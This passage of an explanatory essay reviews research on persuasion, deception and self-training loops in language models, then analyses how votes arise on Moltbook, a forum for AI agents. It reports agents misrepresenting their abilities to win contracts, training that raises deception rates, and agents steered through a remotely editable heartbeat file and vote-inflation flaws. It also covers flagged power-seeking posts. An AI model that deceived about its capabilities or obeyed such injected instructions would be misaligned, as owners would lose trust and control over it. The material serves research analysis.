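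Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with more false claims were not more persuasive once they controlled for the total number of claims. When they told a large Llama model to make things up, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, but it was no more persuasive. Such a small increase is a rather weak test of lying, but both results suggest that falsehood was a by-product of saying more.

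Their training results are less consistent. In one method, a model trained to predict persuasion chose the reply it rated most persuasive from at least 12 candidates at each turn. For open-weight models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Another method, closer to El and Zou's, trained models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This made their claims 4.9 points more accurate but had no clear effect on persuasion. Some of those conversations came from stronger models, so the gain in accuracy may have come from learning from better-informed examples.

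Deception may help a seller more when the buyer has to rely on the seller's claims about itself. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bid for contracts, and those given permission to deceive lied more densely but did not win more often. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, however, competition in the same study led agents that reflected on their results and rewrote their own instructions to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts.

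Training can make a model more or less honest, depending on what it rewards. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that one model deceived in 21% of cases before training, 23–25% after training towards business outcomes, and 17–18% after training towards honesty. These shifts are small, and the study treats them only as an indication of direction.

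### A market with and without selection

El and Zou did not train comparison models on losing or randomly chosen texts, so training on any of a model's own output might have produced some of the same changes. Pilgrim and colleagues included such a control in their market of arithmetic agents, where new agents inherited modified copies of successful agents' system prompts.

Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. The first agents were right 37% of the time and lost an average of 215 units a round. In the other market, each token of output cost one unit, so agents broke even at 100 tokens per answer. The agents didn't know the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so strategy can't explain what followed.

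The control, called the neutral condition, removed agents at random and chose at random whose prompts the new agents inherited, so any change came from drift or from the model's tendencies when varying a prompt.

| | Start | Neutral | Accuracy market | Token market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | about 37% | 67% | 94% | 10% |
| Tokens per problem | about 310 | 383 | 443 | 160 |
| Founding prompts with surviving descendants | 20 | 6.7 | 5.1 | 1.3 |

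Besides the accuracy market's higher accuracy, the token market's lower accuracy and lower token use also differed significantly from the neutral condition.

The rise in accuracy in the neutral condition may well be real. Its p-value was 0.039 before Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for running 12 tests, and 0.117 afterwards. If rewriting pushes prompts towards more careful work, selection in the token market had to overcome that push. Accuracy in the token market fell 27 points from its starting level, but the gap from the neutral condition was 57 points, which is probably closer to the effect of selection.

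The control may understate the effect of selection in the accuracy market. That market replaced only 0.74 agents per round, compared with two in the neutral condition, so its prompts went through far fewer rewrites. They still ended up better, despite having fewer chances to improve through rewriting.

In the neutral condition, shown in the last row of the table, two-thirds of the founding prompts died out by chance, with no preference at all. Someone who saw only the survivors might think that the market had rejected the others. In eight of the token market's ten runs, every final prompt descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition. The token market's late prompts contain lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Prompts in the accuracy market included instructions for agents to double-check their calculations.

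A matching control for El and Zou's experiment would take little extra work. They could pick one text from each pair at random, train on those texts in the same way, and compare the resulting model with the one trained on the winners.

### The pull of rewriting

Chains of models without any voting show how strong the pull of rewriting can be. Perez and colleagues, whose chains ran for fifty steps, measured it by fitting a straight line to each trait:

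final value = I + s × starting value

If s is 0, every text ends up with the same value, wherever it started. If s is between 0 and 1, the chains pull texts towards I ÷ (1 − s), the value at which the start and end are equal. Suppose the line for length is 600 + 0.25 × starting length, in characters. A text of 400 characters then ends at 700, and one of 2,000 ends at 1,100, so both move towards 800. In the experiments, the pull was stronger for toxicity than for length, and fine-tuning a model could change both the strength of the pull and the value it led to.

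Rewriting can change texts in bursts. In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024), a story passed along a chain of 50 agents stayed unaltered for a while, changed in a burst, then settled again. On a forum, an observer could easily mistake such a burst for a response to votes.

### Where repeated retraining leads

El and Zou stopped after one round. For many rounds there is a mathematical result, in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, by Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024). In each round, a model generates K candidates at a time, an audience picks one from each set, and the next model trains on the picks. The theorem rests on several assumptions:

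- Every text has a fixed appeal r, which is the same in every round and has an upper limit.
- The audience picks a text with probability proportional to its weight w = eʳ. A text with twice the weight of its rival wins two times out of three.
- The new model reproduces the distribution of the picks exactly, so there is no transmission change and no drift.
- The first model already produces some texts with the highest appeal.

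When K is large, the update is simple:

new share = old share × w ÷ average w

This is the update rule given at the start for votes, with weight in place of votes. A small K slows selection because a text's share can grow by at most a factor of K in one round.

Suppose 60% of a model's sales pitches are plain, 30% contain accurate details and 10% contain invented ones. The audience can't check the details and likes accurate and invented ones equally, so both kinds of detailed pitch have the same weight, here 2, compared with 1 for plain pitches. The average weight is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. After one round, the share of plain pitches falls to 0.6 ÷ 1.4 = 43%, and the share with invented details rises to 0.1 × 2 ÷ 1.4 = 14%.

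| Round | Plain | Accurate details | Invented details | Plain, if half the data is original | Invented details, if half the data is original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 14% | 51% | 12% |
| 2 | 27% | 55% | 18% | 47% | 13% |
| 3 | 16% | 63% | 21% | 45% | 14% |
| Limit | 0% | 75% | 25% | 44% | 14% |

Invented details become two and a half times as common, although the audience never preferred them to accurate ones. If they were slightly more appealing, with a weight of 2.2, they would overtake accurate details after 12 rounds and eventually replace everything else.

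Ferbach and colleagues prove that this happens in general. In the limit, only the texts with the highest appeal remain, in the same proportions to one another as in the first model's output. The average weight rises in every round by an amount that depends on how much the weights vary. With a large K, the rise is the variance of the weights divided by their average, which is the Price equation's selection term with weight as the trait. Change stops when all remaining texts have the same appeal.

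Mixing in original data prevents this collapse because it puts the losing texts back every round. If half the training data always comes from the original distribution, plain pitches can never fall below 30%, half their original share, whatever the audience likes. In the example they settle at 44%, where selection removes as many as the original data restores. The average appeal still ends up higher than at the start, as Ferbach and colleagues prove for any mixture of this kind.

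They also prove a limit on how far the model can move from the original data, but the guarantee holds only if original data makes up more than half of the mixture when the audience chooses between two texts, and more than three-quarters when it chooses among four.

Their experiments used small pictures of ten kinds of object instead of text. When the audience was a program that selected for aeroplanes, almost all the pictures were aeroplanes after ten rounds of retraining. In a second test, the program selected for any picture it could classify confidently. This rule didn't specify any of the ten kinds, but some are easier to classify, and their shares became increasingly unequal. When two-thirds of the data were original pictures, the shares stayed roughly equal and confidence still rose.

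This protection may fail if someone manipulates the votes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) repeated the picture experiment with hostile curators and found that a limited amount of real data was not enough to stop them.

Real training also breaks the assumptions. A model learns imperfectly and adds its own habits, as the chains of rewriting show. It may also produce kinds of text that the first model never wrote, so training doesn't have to end at the best of the initial text. The audience's preferences may change too, especially if the audience is the model being trained.

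### Models that grade their own training data

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues used one model as both writer and judge. A version of Llama 2 70B wrote four answers to each prompt and scored each answer three times on a five-point scale. For each prompt, the researchers trained the model to favour the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one. The new model then wrote and graded the data for the next round.

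| Model | Average answer length (characters) | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,092 | 9.9% |
| Second | 1,552 | 15.4% |
| Third | 2,552 | 20.4% |

Answers became more than twice as long over two rounds of self-grading. Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that length might explain some of the higher win rates, since GPT-4 could share the model's verbosity bias. But when they compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, they thought the answers had improved. The model's judgments also agreed with human rankings in 81.7% of pairs, up from 78.7%.

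The scoring instructions may have encouraged both the length and an AI assistant's style. One of the five points was for an answer that addressed the question comprehensively and was "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective". A model trained on such scores learns to write more like an AI assistant because that style helps earn the point.

Later work showed that the lengthening could get much worse. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), a separate scoring model graded the answers. After three rounds of training, the answers were about three times as long as GPT-4's and contained meaningless repetition. The win rate corrected for length was only 12%, far below the uncorrected rate. Adding a length penalty to the training largely prevented this.

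*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) changed how the winner was chosen instead. It treated all answers with scores near the top as equally good and picked the shortest as the winner, then picked the longest answer near the bottom as the loser. If scores run from 3 to 5 and the top group covers the upper 40% of that range, the group starts at 4.2, so a 1,700-character answer scoring 4.3 beats a 2,600-character answer scoring 4.9. Over four rounds, the average length went from 1,943 to 2,003 characters, while the length-corrected win rate rose from 25% to 39%. Without the rule in the last round, answers averaged 2,212 characters.

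The rule controlled length but did not prevent the judge from developing other biases. The judge also compared pairs of its own judgments to produce training data for its judging. At first it preferred the judgment that gave the higher score 63% of the time. After one round of training it did so 98% of the time, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. The average score it gave to a fixed set of answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5.

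## How votes are cast on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents

In most experiments so far, researchers chose the voters, the texts they saw and the question they answered. Nobody controls all of these on a live forum such as Moltbook. The site has recorded millions of upvotes, but they don't reliably show what models like to read. An upvote can come from a model's own choice, a line in an instruction file, a script or a person, and the total counts them all the same.

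### A forum for software assistants

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook on January 27, 2026. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, Schlicht described the idea to a personal AI agent and soon had a working prototype. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a free program by Peter Steinberger that runs an agent on its owner's computer and connects it to files and messaging apps. Most of Moltbook's members run on OpenClaw or one of its offshoots.

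Moltbook closely follows Reddit. Agents post in communities called submolts, comment on one another's posts, and vote posts and comments up or down. Each upvote adds one point to the author's karma and each downvote removes one (*How do AI agents talk about science and research?*, 2026). Agents can request posts sorted by Hot, New, Top or Rising. Hot should balance votes against age, so that popular posts rise and then drop below newer ones.

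Meta announced in March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook and hiring its founders, Schlicht and Ben Parr, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). OpenAI had hired Steinberger a month earlier.

Estimates of Moltbook's size vary widely. Moltbook once claimed more than 2.8 million agents on its homepage, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). But *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found only 175,036 different agents by the end of March, when the site reported 2.4 million posts and 14.3 million comments. The newest figures, from the October revision of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), cover more than 4 million posts, 19 million comments and about 185,000 active agents. If the two agent counts are comparable, the site kept gaining posts after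 the sale but added few new agents.

### From a timer to a vote

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, and Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describe how an OpenClaw agent comes to vote:

1. The owner tells the agent to join. The agent registers, the owner confirms by email and with a post on X, and the agent installs Moltbook's skill file, a document that lists the site's commands.
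2. Following the skill file, the agent adds Moltbook to its heartbeat, a timer that wakes it without any message from the owner. The original instruction, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, was to check in if at least four hours had passed. Moltbook shortened this to 30 minutes on February 5.
3. At each check-in, the agent downloads a second file, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server and works through it.
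4. The agent requests some posts, such as the 15 newest from its own subscriptions, the 15 newest on the whole site or the top 10 in the Hot order.
5. To upvote a post, the agent sends a command containing the post's identification number. In a copy of the skill file on skills.cat, the site's reply confirms the vote and suggests following the author.

Agents download heartbeat.md again at each check-in, so whoever edits it can change the routine of every connected agent within hours. Owners usually don't see these check-ins. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenClaw hides them from the chat window but runs them in the same session as the owner's conversation. The model's context may therefore include the owner's recent messages when it votes, and two agents running on the same model could vote differently because their owners had been discussing different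 things.

The feed also limits what an agent can vote for. When Zenity Labs studied the site, automated cryptocurrency posts were arriving every few seconds in the main community, and an ordinary post stayed among the 15 newest for less than a minute. Elsewhere, Zenity puts this time at five to ten minutes. An agent that checks the feed every 30 minutes, at a random moment, has about a 3% chance of seeing a post that stays listed for one minute and a 33% chance of seeing one that stays for ten. Most agents would never see the post, so a low vote count would be weak evidence of their preferences.

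Some posts stayed near the top of the Hot order for more than 17 days, so agents fetched them repeatedly. An agent can add a new comment each time, but a second upvote on the same post cancels the first. An agent that upvoted a stuck post at every check-in for exactly 17 days would send 816 upvotes, which would cancel out and leave no vote. This may help explain why De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that upvotes rise less than proportionally with the size of a discussion, unlike on human forums.

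### Few votes, and almost none against

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook over 40 days, from its launch to March 9:

| | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,312,238 | 6,706,026 |
| Upvotes | 3,156,630 | 851,483 |
| Average upvotes | 2.40 | 0.13 |
| Median upvotes | 0 | 0 |
| Share with no upvotes | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Downvotes | 19,340 | 1,084 |

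Posts on Moltbook received 163 upvotes for every downvote. Zerhoudi and colleagues note that downvotes typically make up 10% to 20% of votes on Reddit. Without downvotes, a post that a thousand agents read and disliked has the same score, zero, as a post that no agent saw.

Comment votes are rare and unevenly spread. About 181,000 comments received at least one upvote, and these averaged 4.7 upvotes each, close to the 5.2 average for upvoted posts. If agents had occasionally upvoted comments at random, most of these comments would have had only one vote. The concentration may come from a few very visible discussions or from groups of accounts voting together.

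The top 1% of agents also received 43.5% of upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues measured this inequality with Gini coefficients, but their April 2026 paper gives two values for each: 0.776 and 0.779 for upvotes across posts, 0.901 and 0.931 for upvotes across agents, and 0.966 and 0.935 for karma. Votes were very concentrated by either value, but the discrepancies make the exact figures a poor basis for comparing Moltbook with other sites.

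### Why length predicted comments but hardly votes

Long posts were much more likely to draw a response. Posts with engagement averaged 147 words and ignored posts averaged 34. Only 16.6% of posts with ten words or fewer got any engagement, compared with 84.8% of those with at least 500 words. But the correlation between a post's word count and its upvotes was just 0.063. The number of comments was a better guide to upvotes, with a correlation of 0.317. (The study sometimes uses "engagement" for comments alone and sometimes for comments or upvotes.)

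Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the contrast between comments and votes to the check-in routine, which led agents to comment but had no explicit step for voting. This could explain why votes were scarce, but not why the votes that agents did cast hardly depended on post length, since an agent that rarely votes could still favor long posts. Comments may depend more on length than votes do because a long post gives a model more to reply to.

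Spam probably accounts for some of the link between length and comments. In the largest community, 64.1% of posts were automated commands for creating cryptocurrency tokens, each a short line of code. These made up about 533,000 posts, or 41% of all posts on the site. If agents ignored these commands, long posts would get more comments on average even if length made no difference among ordinary posts.

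The two results also use different statistics. The engagement rate counts whether a post got any response, but a correlation with total upvotes depends heavily on the few posts with enormous totals. Suppose a forum has 500 short posts and 500 long ones. If 100 of the short posts and 400 of the long ones get one vote each, and the rest get none, the correlation between being long and getting votes is 0.60. If one of those 400 long posts gets 1,000 votes instead of one, the correlation falls to 0.04, although long posts are still four times as likely to receive a vote.

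Moltbook's votes are at least that lopsided, with a median of zero and a maximum of 7,858. The figure of 0.063 is therefore weak evidence that agents were indifferent to length, and it doesn't show that the models behind them lack the verbosity bias that some judges showed when given padded answers. A better test would be to remove the token spam and compare the shares of short and long posts that got at least one upvote.

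The correlation of 0.317 between comments and upvotes is also hard to interpret, and it contradicts the paper's statement that the two are "completely decoupled". Zerhoudi and colleagues suspect a feedback loop, in which early upvotes make a post more visible and so bring comments and more upvotes. Agents might also comment and vote more on posts by well-known authors, or on posts that happened to appear when many agents were checking in. Moltbook has no equivalent of the song experiment's independent world to separate these explanations.

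### Do agents vote only when a checklist includes it?

Moltbook's skill file included advice to upvote helpful posts, but the early version of heartbeat.md that Zenity Labs describes suggested only a rhythm for checking messages, reading the feed, browsing, posting and creating communities. Around March 1, Moltbook redesigned the file and added an instruction to "upvote every post or comment you genuinely enjoy". Zerhoudi and colleagues found the new wording in an archived copy from March 5 and compared activity before and after that date:

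| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 33,868 | 17,616 |
| Posts with at least one upvote | 62.5% | 60.9% |
| Comments with at least one upvote | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| Median wait for a first comment | 61.7 seconds | 68.4 seconds |

They conclude that agents ignored the advice until it became an explicit step. The evidence for this is thin. The new instruction covered both comments and posts, but the share of comments with upvotes rose by about a tenth while the share of posts with upvotes fell slightly. The number of posts per day also halved, so agents could have given more attention to each comment. The data cover only four days after the change, so the newest posts had less time to collect votes, which may hide a real increase.

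"Ignored" is also too strong for the earlier period, since accounts cast most of the 3.2 million upvotes on posts before the redesign. The site had 6.7 million comments but only 4 million upvotes in total, even though upvoting takes far less work than commenting, which is a better sign that voting lacked a prompt. Repeat votes that cancelled each other may explain some of that gap.

The same redesign gives stronger evidence that instructions affect posting. It included the line "Do NOT post just because it's been a while", and daily posts then fell by 48%. Other large changes came from limits rather than advice. For example, when Moltbook capped what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, their average number of first-day actions fell by 88%. This drop shows little about how models respond to wording, because the site can enforce a cap whatever a model writes.

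An experiment could settle whether a voting step in their checklist makes agents vote more. A researcher would save one feed, show it to many copies of the same model, and randomly give half of them a checklist with the step. The difference in the number of votes between the two halves would be the step's effect. The results would also show whether the extra votes go to the same posts as the voluntary ones, which matters more for selection. The ranking would stay about the same if the step only made agents vote more often, but the step would reinforce the existing ranking if it made them upvote whatever came first.

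Owners can also add their own instructions. Implexa's *Moltbook Fanboy Skill* gives an agent the five most-liked posts of the past 24 hours and has it decide which ones deserve a like, so the agent never votes for a post outside the top five. Another instruction file on Implexa recommends upvoting 5 to 10 interesting posts every 75 to 90 minutes. An agent that always met this quota would cast roughly 80 to 190 votes a day. A hundred such agents would supply 10% to 24% of the roughly 79,000 upvotes that posts received on an average day.

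An activity log on ChatBotKit shows that one agent read Moltbook's Hot feed and then tried to upvote the top five posts as a step in its checklist. Moltbook rejected the votes because the owner hadn't finished setting up the account. If the votes had gone through, they would have helped whichever posts were already ahead. The result would look like herding even if the model hadn't used the vote counts.

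### Karma and vote totals that don't add up

Some of the karma in Zerhoudi and colleagues' Moltbook data cannot have come from ordinary votes on the posts they collected. The account with the most karma had 235,000 points and only four posts. The most upvoted post in the data had 7,858 upvotes, so four posts could have earned at most about 31,000 points. The five accounts with the most karma had 551,000 points in total and averaged ten posts each. If all fifty posts had received 7,858 upvotes, they would have earned only about 393,000 points. Votes on comments or deleted posts might account for some of the difference, but Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that someone allocated the karma from outside the normal system.

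Such accounts also make it hard to tell whether karma reflects popularity. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.001 between karma and followers, while *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) found 0.43 and interpreted karma as a sign of trust. The samples differ, and a few accounts with very high karma and almost no followers could explain much of the gap, as one extreme post did in the example with 1,000 posts.

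Early vote totals on single posts were even less plausible. altsoph's *Moltbook Anatomy* reported hundreds of thousands of upvotes on individual posts in the main community, which then had 6,085 subscribers. Agents may have been able to vote without subscribing, but Zerhoudi and colleagues found only 120,811 agents that posted anything during the first 40 days, so one vote per agent could hardly produce such totals. The largest total in their data was 7,858, perhaps because their collection missed the inflated posts or because Moltbook had corrected or deleted them.

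A programming error could have inflated vote totals on Moltbook. If the site checks for an earlier vote by the same agent before recording a new one, an agent's script could send a hundred upvotes at once, and all of them may pass the check before any is recorded. In *We sent an undercover agent to lurk on Moltbook*, Spinner and Illingworth report finding posts from early February that described a flaw of this kind in the site's voting system. They also describe a post with 26,729 upvotes whose author predicted that it would reach first place and apologised for tricking agents into upvoting it. They think agents responded to the confident prediction, but a script that exploited the flaw could have produced the same total.

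In late January, security researchers at Wiz found that anyone could read and change Moltbook's database, and so could alter votes without exploiting the voting system (*Hacking Moltbook*). They tested this access by editing a live post. The database contained an account with 502,223 karma and 18 followers. Moltbook had fixed the flaw by February 1, and Wiz warned that it cast doubt on all posts, votes and karma from before the fix. Votes from the first few days are therefore especially poor evidence, although those days produced many of the site's best-known posts.

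### People and scripts behind the votes

Even a genuine vote may not show what a model prefers. Spinner and Illingworth built an account called MoltbookLurker, which used Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize three to five themes in recent posts, then upvoted every post the summary cited. An upvote from this account meant only that a post illustrated a theme. The program also cut each post to 500 characters before Claude read it, so nothing after the first few sentences could affect the vote. Spinner and Illingworth disclosed the voting rule at the end of every summary, but other accounts may follow similar rules without disclosing them.

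People can also direct an agent or post in its place. Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed at the time, or 88 agents per owner, and that the site had no way to check whether an account belonged to an AI agent. Zerhoudi and colleagues instead found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, nearly all with exactly one agent each, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But one person can have several X accounts. The median account had no followers, and 71% had both a default picture and an empty biography, as one would expect if some owners had opened a new X account for every agent.

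Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to try to distinguish independent agents from those that people were directing. An agent that acts on a timer should post at regular intervals, while one that a person prompts should post irregularly. Li scored each account by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced.

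Li also traced six viral phenomena, including a religion and declarations of hostility to humanity, to the first accounts that posted about them. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four began with accounts that showed signs of human involvement, one came from the platform's design, and the origin of the sixth was unclear.

The timing measure probably undercounts independent agents, however. Suppose an agent checks in at perfectly regular intervals and has a fixed chance p of posting each time. Its score is then √(1 − p):

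| Chance of posting at each check-in | Timing score | Li's class |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.32 | Autonomous |
| 50% | 0.71 | In between |
| 10% | 0.95 | In between |

An agent must post at more than three-quarters of its check-ins to count as autonomous, but the suggestion in Moltbook's file was to post only "when you have something to share". The site's 44-hour shutdown and the switch to a 30-minute timer would have made the gaps between posts even more irregular, and could have pushed the measure of irregularity above 1 for some independent agents.

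Zerhoudi and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from irregular timing. Of the 100 most active accounts still posting or commenting near the end of their study, 99 were irregular, with rapid bursts of activity followed by silence. One had a median gap of 0.012 seconds, far too short for a person to type. These accounts were evidently scripts. Irregular timing can come from a person, a script or a model that posts only sometimes, so it alone can't show who chose the content.

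Li's stronger evidence of human involvement comes from the shutdown. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests that their owners were paying attention, but not necessarily that they wrote the posts. None of these percentages measures voting. An owner could dictate an agent's posts and leave its votes to the model, or the reverse.

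### When a vote would count as evidence of taste

A researcher can't learn a model's taste from public vote totals alone, because the totals don't show which model cast each vote, what posts it could see or what instructions it had.

Suppose 2,000 agents see a post that is stuck in the Hot feed and 40 upvote it, while 50 agents see a new post before it disappears and 5 upvote it. The first post has eight times as many votes, but only 2% of the agents that saw it upvoted it, compared with 10% for the second. If 30 of the first post's 40 votes came from agents with instructions to upvote whatever was on top, only 10 of the other 1,970 agents upvoted it, or about 0.5%. The second post would then be roughly twenty times as popular among agents without such instructions, although the site would rank it far lower.

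Researchers can recover some of the missing information. Archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files show the instructions agents received from the site at different times, and frequent snapshots of the feeds would show which posts an agent could have fetched. Owners' private instructions and the models' identities are harder to obtain. Only 1.5% of agents named a model in their profile, and 89% of those named Claude, so researchers couldn't tell from even a reliable vote total whether one model or many had a preference. A private copy of the forum, like the one Zhang and colleagues built for security tests, would let researchers choose the models and instructions and record every post an agent reads before it votes.

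## Which Moltbook posts won votes and what their authors did next

Moltbook's vote totals reflect scripts, owners' instructions and errors as well as models' choices, so they can't isolate what models like. They can still show which posts did better, and whether authors wrote differently after a post did well.

### Philosophy, comments and upvotes

For *How do AI agents talk about science and research?*, Oliver Wieczorek searched Moltbook in late February 2026 for words such as "science", "theory" and "experiment" and found 357 posts. A program sorted these posts and their replies by meaning into 60 topics, which Wieczorek combined by hand into ten groups, such as philosophy, AI identity and human culture. Philosophical posts received 1.58 times as many upvotes as other posts with the same number of comments and the same tone. No other group had a significant effect on upvotes.

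The philosophy result is not very secure. Its standard error implies a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 2.3. If topic made no difference, ten independent tests at the 5% level would still have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result, and the philosophy effect (p ≈ 0.016) would not be significant after correcting for this. The other nine results don't show that voters were indifferent to those topics. Posts about malicious content had an even higher estimate, 3.3 times the upvotes, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from chance.

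Topic had a clearer effect on comments. Five of the ten groups, including philosophy, AI identity and technical discussions, drew significantly more comments, and human culture drew fewer. Because philosophical posts also drew more comments, their overall lead in upvotes is probably larger than 1.58. Ranking depends on the overall lead, since the feed doesn't adjust votes for comments.

Moltbook posts with longer discussions also tend to get fewer upvotes per comment. In the October 2026 version of their study, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that average upvotes grow with the number of comments raised to the power 0.79, so a post with ten times the comments gets about 6.2 times the upvotes on average. On Reddit the exponent is about 1, so ten times the comments go with about ten times the upvotes.

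They tested four explanations for the gap and rejected them all:

- **Downvotes.** Large discussions might attract more downvotes, but these were only 0.31% of 13.5 million votes, and subtracting them left the exponent at 0.79.
- **The author's standing.** Agents might vote for well-known authors whatever the size of the discussion. Upvotes did correlate more strongly with the author's karma (0.48) and followers (0.46) than with discussion size (0.32), but the exponent stayed below 1 among authors of similar standing.
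- **Timing.** Votes might stop before comments do. After 24 hours, however, posts already had 99.4% of the upvotes and 98.3% of the comments that they would have after three days.
- **Arguments.** Disagreement might attract replies without approval, but the exponent was slightly lower in discussions where agents mostly agreed.

The correlations between votes and an author's standing don't show that reputation wins votes, because votes can also raise standing. Karma includes the votes on the post itself, and Moltbook suggests following an author whenever an agent upvotes one of their posts.

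There may be a simpler explanation, since agents can comment on a post repeatedly but upvote it only once. The study's spam filter removed posts where the number of different commenters was less than 20% of the number of comments, so it would keep a discussion in which every agent commented four times. Counting commenters instead of comments would test this explanation. If upvotes grew in proportion to the number of different commenters, agents would be approving of popular posts much as people do.

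### Did posts about power win most of the votes?

PropensityLabs' early analysis, *Power Seeking Agents Are Winning on MoltBook*, used a Gemini model to check the 1,000 most upvoted posts for power-seeking, meaning attempts to gain or keep influence that a system's designers didn't intend. The model flagged 93 posts by 65 authors, who made up 0.52% of all authors on the site but had received 64.3% of all upvotes.

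That figure includes every upvote the 65 authors ever received, including those on posts unrelated to power. PropensityLabs also reports that flagged posts got about 1.5 times as many upvotes as unflagged ones. If so, the 93 flagged posts received about 13% of the upvotes in the top 1,000 (93 × 1.5 ÷ (93 × 1.5 + 907)), and at most that share of all upvotes on the site. At least three-quarters of the 65 authors' upvotes must therefore have gone to other posts.

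The authors were also bound to be popular, because the model searched for them only among the most upvoted posts. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of Moltbook posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. Almost any group of authors drawn from the top posts would therefore have a large share of the upvotes, whatever they wrote about.

The definition of power-seeking was also broad. It included strategies for gaining karma, so a post asking for upvotes could count. PropensityLabs lists lobster emojis among its examples of hidden communication. One account, Senator_Tommy, wrote 23% of the flagged posts. *Humans can post on moltbook* shows that anyone can submit a post by hand through the site's API, so people may have written some of the others.

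The vote counts are doubtful because the analysis used data from the site's early days, when errors and outside access could inflate totals. The 65 authors received 64.3% of upvotes but only 11.9% of comments. Inflated votes would produce such a gap, but popular accounts might also have one for other reasons.

The 1.5-fold lead of flagged posts is more informative than the 64.3%, but it compares popular posts only with other popular posts. A better test would have the same model check a random sample of all posts. If it also flagged 9% of those, power-seeking posts would be no more common among popular posts than among posts overall. PropensityLabs also looked for signs that agents imitated power-seeking posts they had seen, and found none.

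### MoltNet's two measures of change

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim that votes changed writing on Moltbook. They followed 148,000 agents through the site's first month and compared each agent's activity before and after its most upvoted post.

One measure is the share of an agent's posts that come after its most upvoted one. If an agent wrote ten posts and the fourth got the most upvotes, its score is 60%, because six of the ten came later. Across about 45,000 agents, the average was about 60% for those with the most karma and fell steadily to about 35% for those with a karma of 5. Feng and colleagues treat any score over 50% as a sign that agents post more after a reward, and conclude that votes encourage posting, especially among popular agents.

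Many agents have a persona, a short public description of who they are and what interests them. The other measure is how similar an agent's posts are to its persona, which Feng and colleagues calculated from embeddings of both. For 9,214 agents with a long enough persona and at least three posts, average similarity fell from 0.345 before the most upvoted post to 0.256 after it. It fell for 71% of these agents, and those with the most upvotes on their top post were more likely to drift from their personas.

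*The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) lists a shift "toward upvoted patterns" among the earlier findings about Moltbook. MoltNet's second measure can't show this shift because it tracks distance from the persona, and an agent can move away from its persona without becoming more like the posts that win votes.

### Can the same pattern arise without a response to votes?

Suppose votes have no effect on an agent, and its most upvoted post is equally likely to be any of its n posts. The expected share of posts after it is then

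(n − 1) ÷ (2n)

because the top post itself never counts as "after". This is 33% for an agent with three posts, 43% for one with seven (the average in MoltNet) and just under 50% for one with a hundred. So 50% is the most that chance would produce, and agents with few posts will score well below it. They also tend to have little karma, since they have had fewer chances to earn any. The fall from high-karma to low-karma agents could therefore be partly arithmetic, and the 35% at the bottom is what chance predicts for agents with three or four posts.

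Chance alone can't explain an average of 60%, but a larger early audience can. The number of active agents peaked at about 124,000 a week soon after the launch and then fell by more than 90%, according to De Marzo, Marin and Garcia. An agent's early posts had many more potential voters than its later ones, so its most upvoted post would often be an early one, followed by most of its other posts.

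Differences in how long accounts stay active add to this. Suppose two agents each write five posts a week, and each one's most successful post is the last of its first week. If one stops after two weeks, 5 of its 10 posts come after that success, so it scores 50%. If the other continues for four weeks, 15 of its 20 posts do, so it scores 75%, and it has had twice as long to collect karma. Neither changed its posting rate, but the agent with more karma appears to have responded more strongly to its reward.

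The switch to a 30-minute check-in timer also happened during MoltNet's observation period and gave agents eight times as many opportunities to post. An agent that had its greatest success in the first week could easily have posted more afterwards because of the timer.

Karma is a poor way to sort the agents. Karma totals in MoltNet reach 14.6 million, more than all the votes that De Marzo, Marin and Garcia counted on about 4.2 million posts in eight months. If false totals belong mostly to accounts from the first few days, the high-karma group contains many agents with early top posts.

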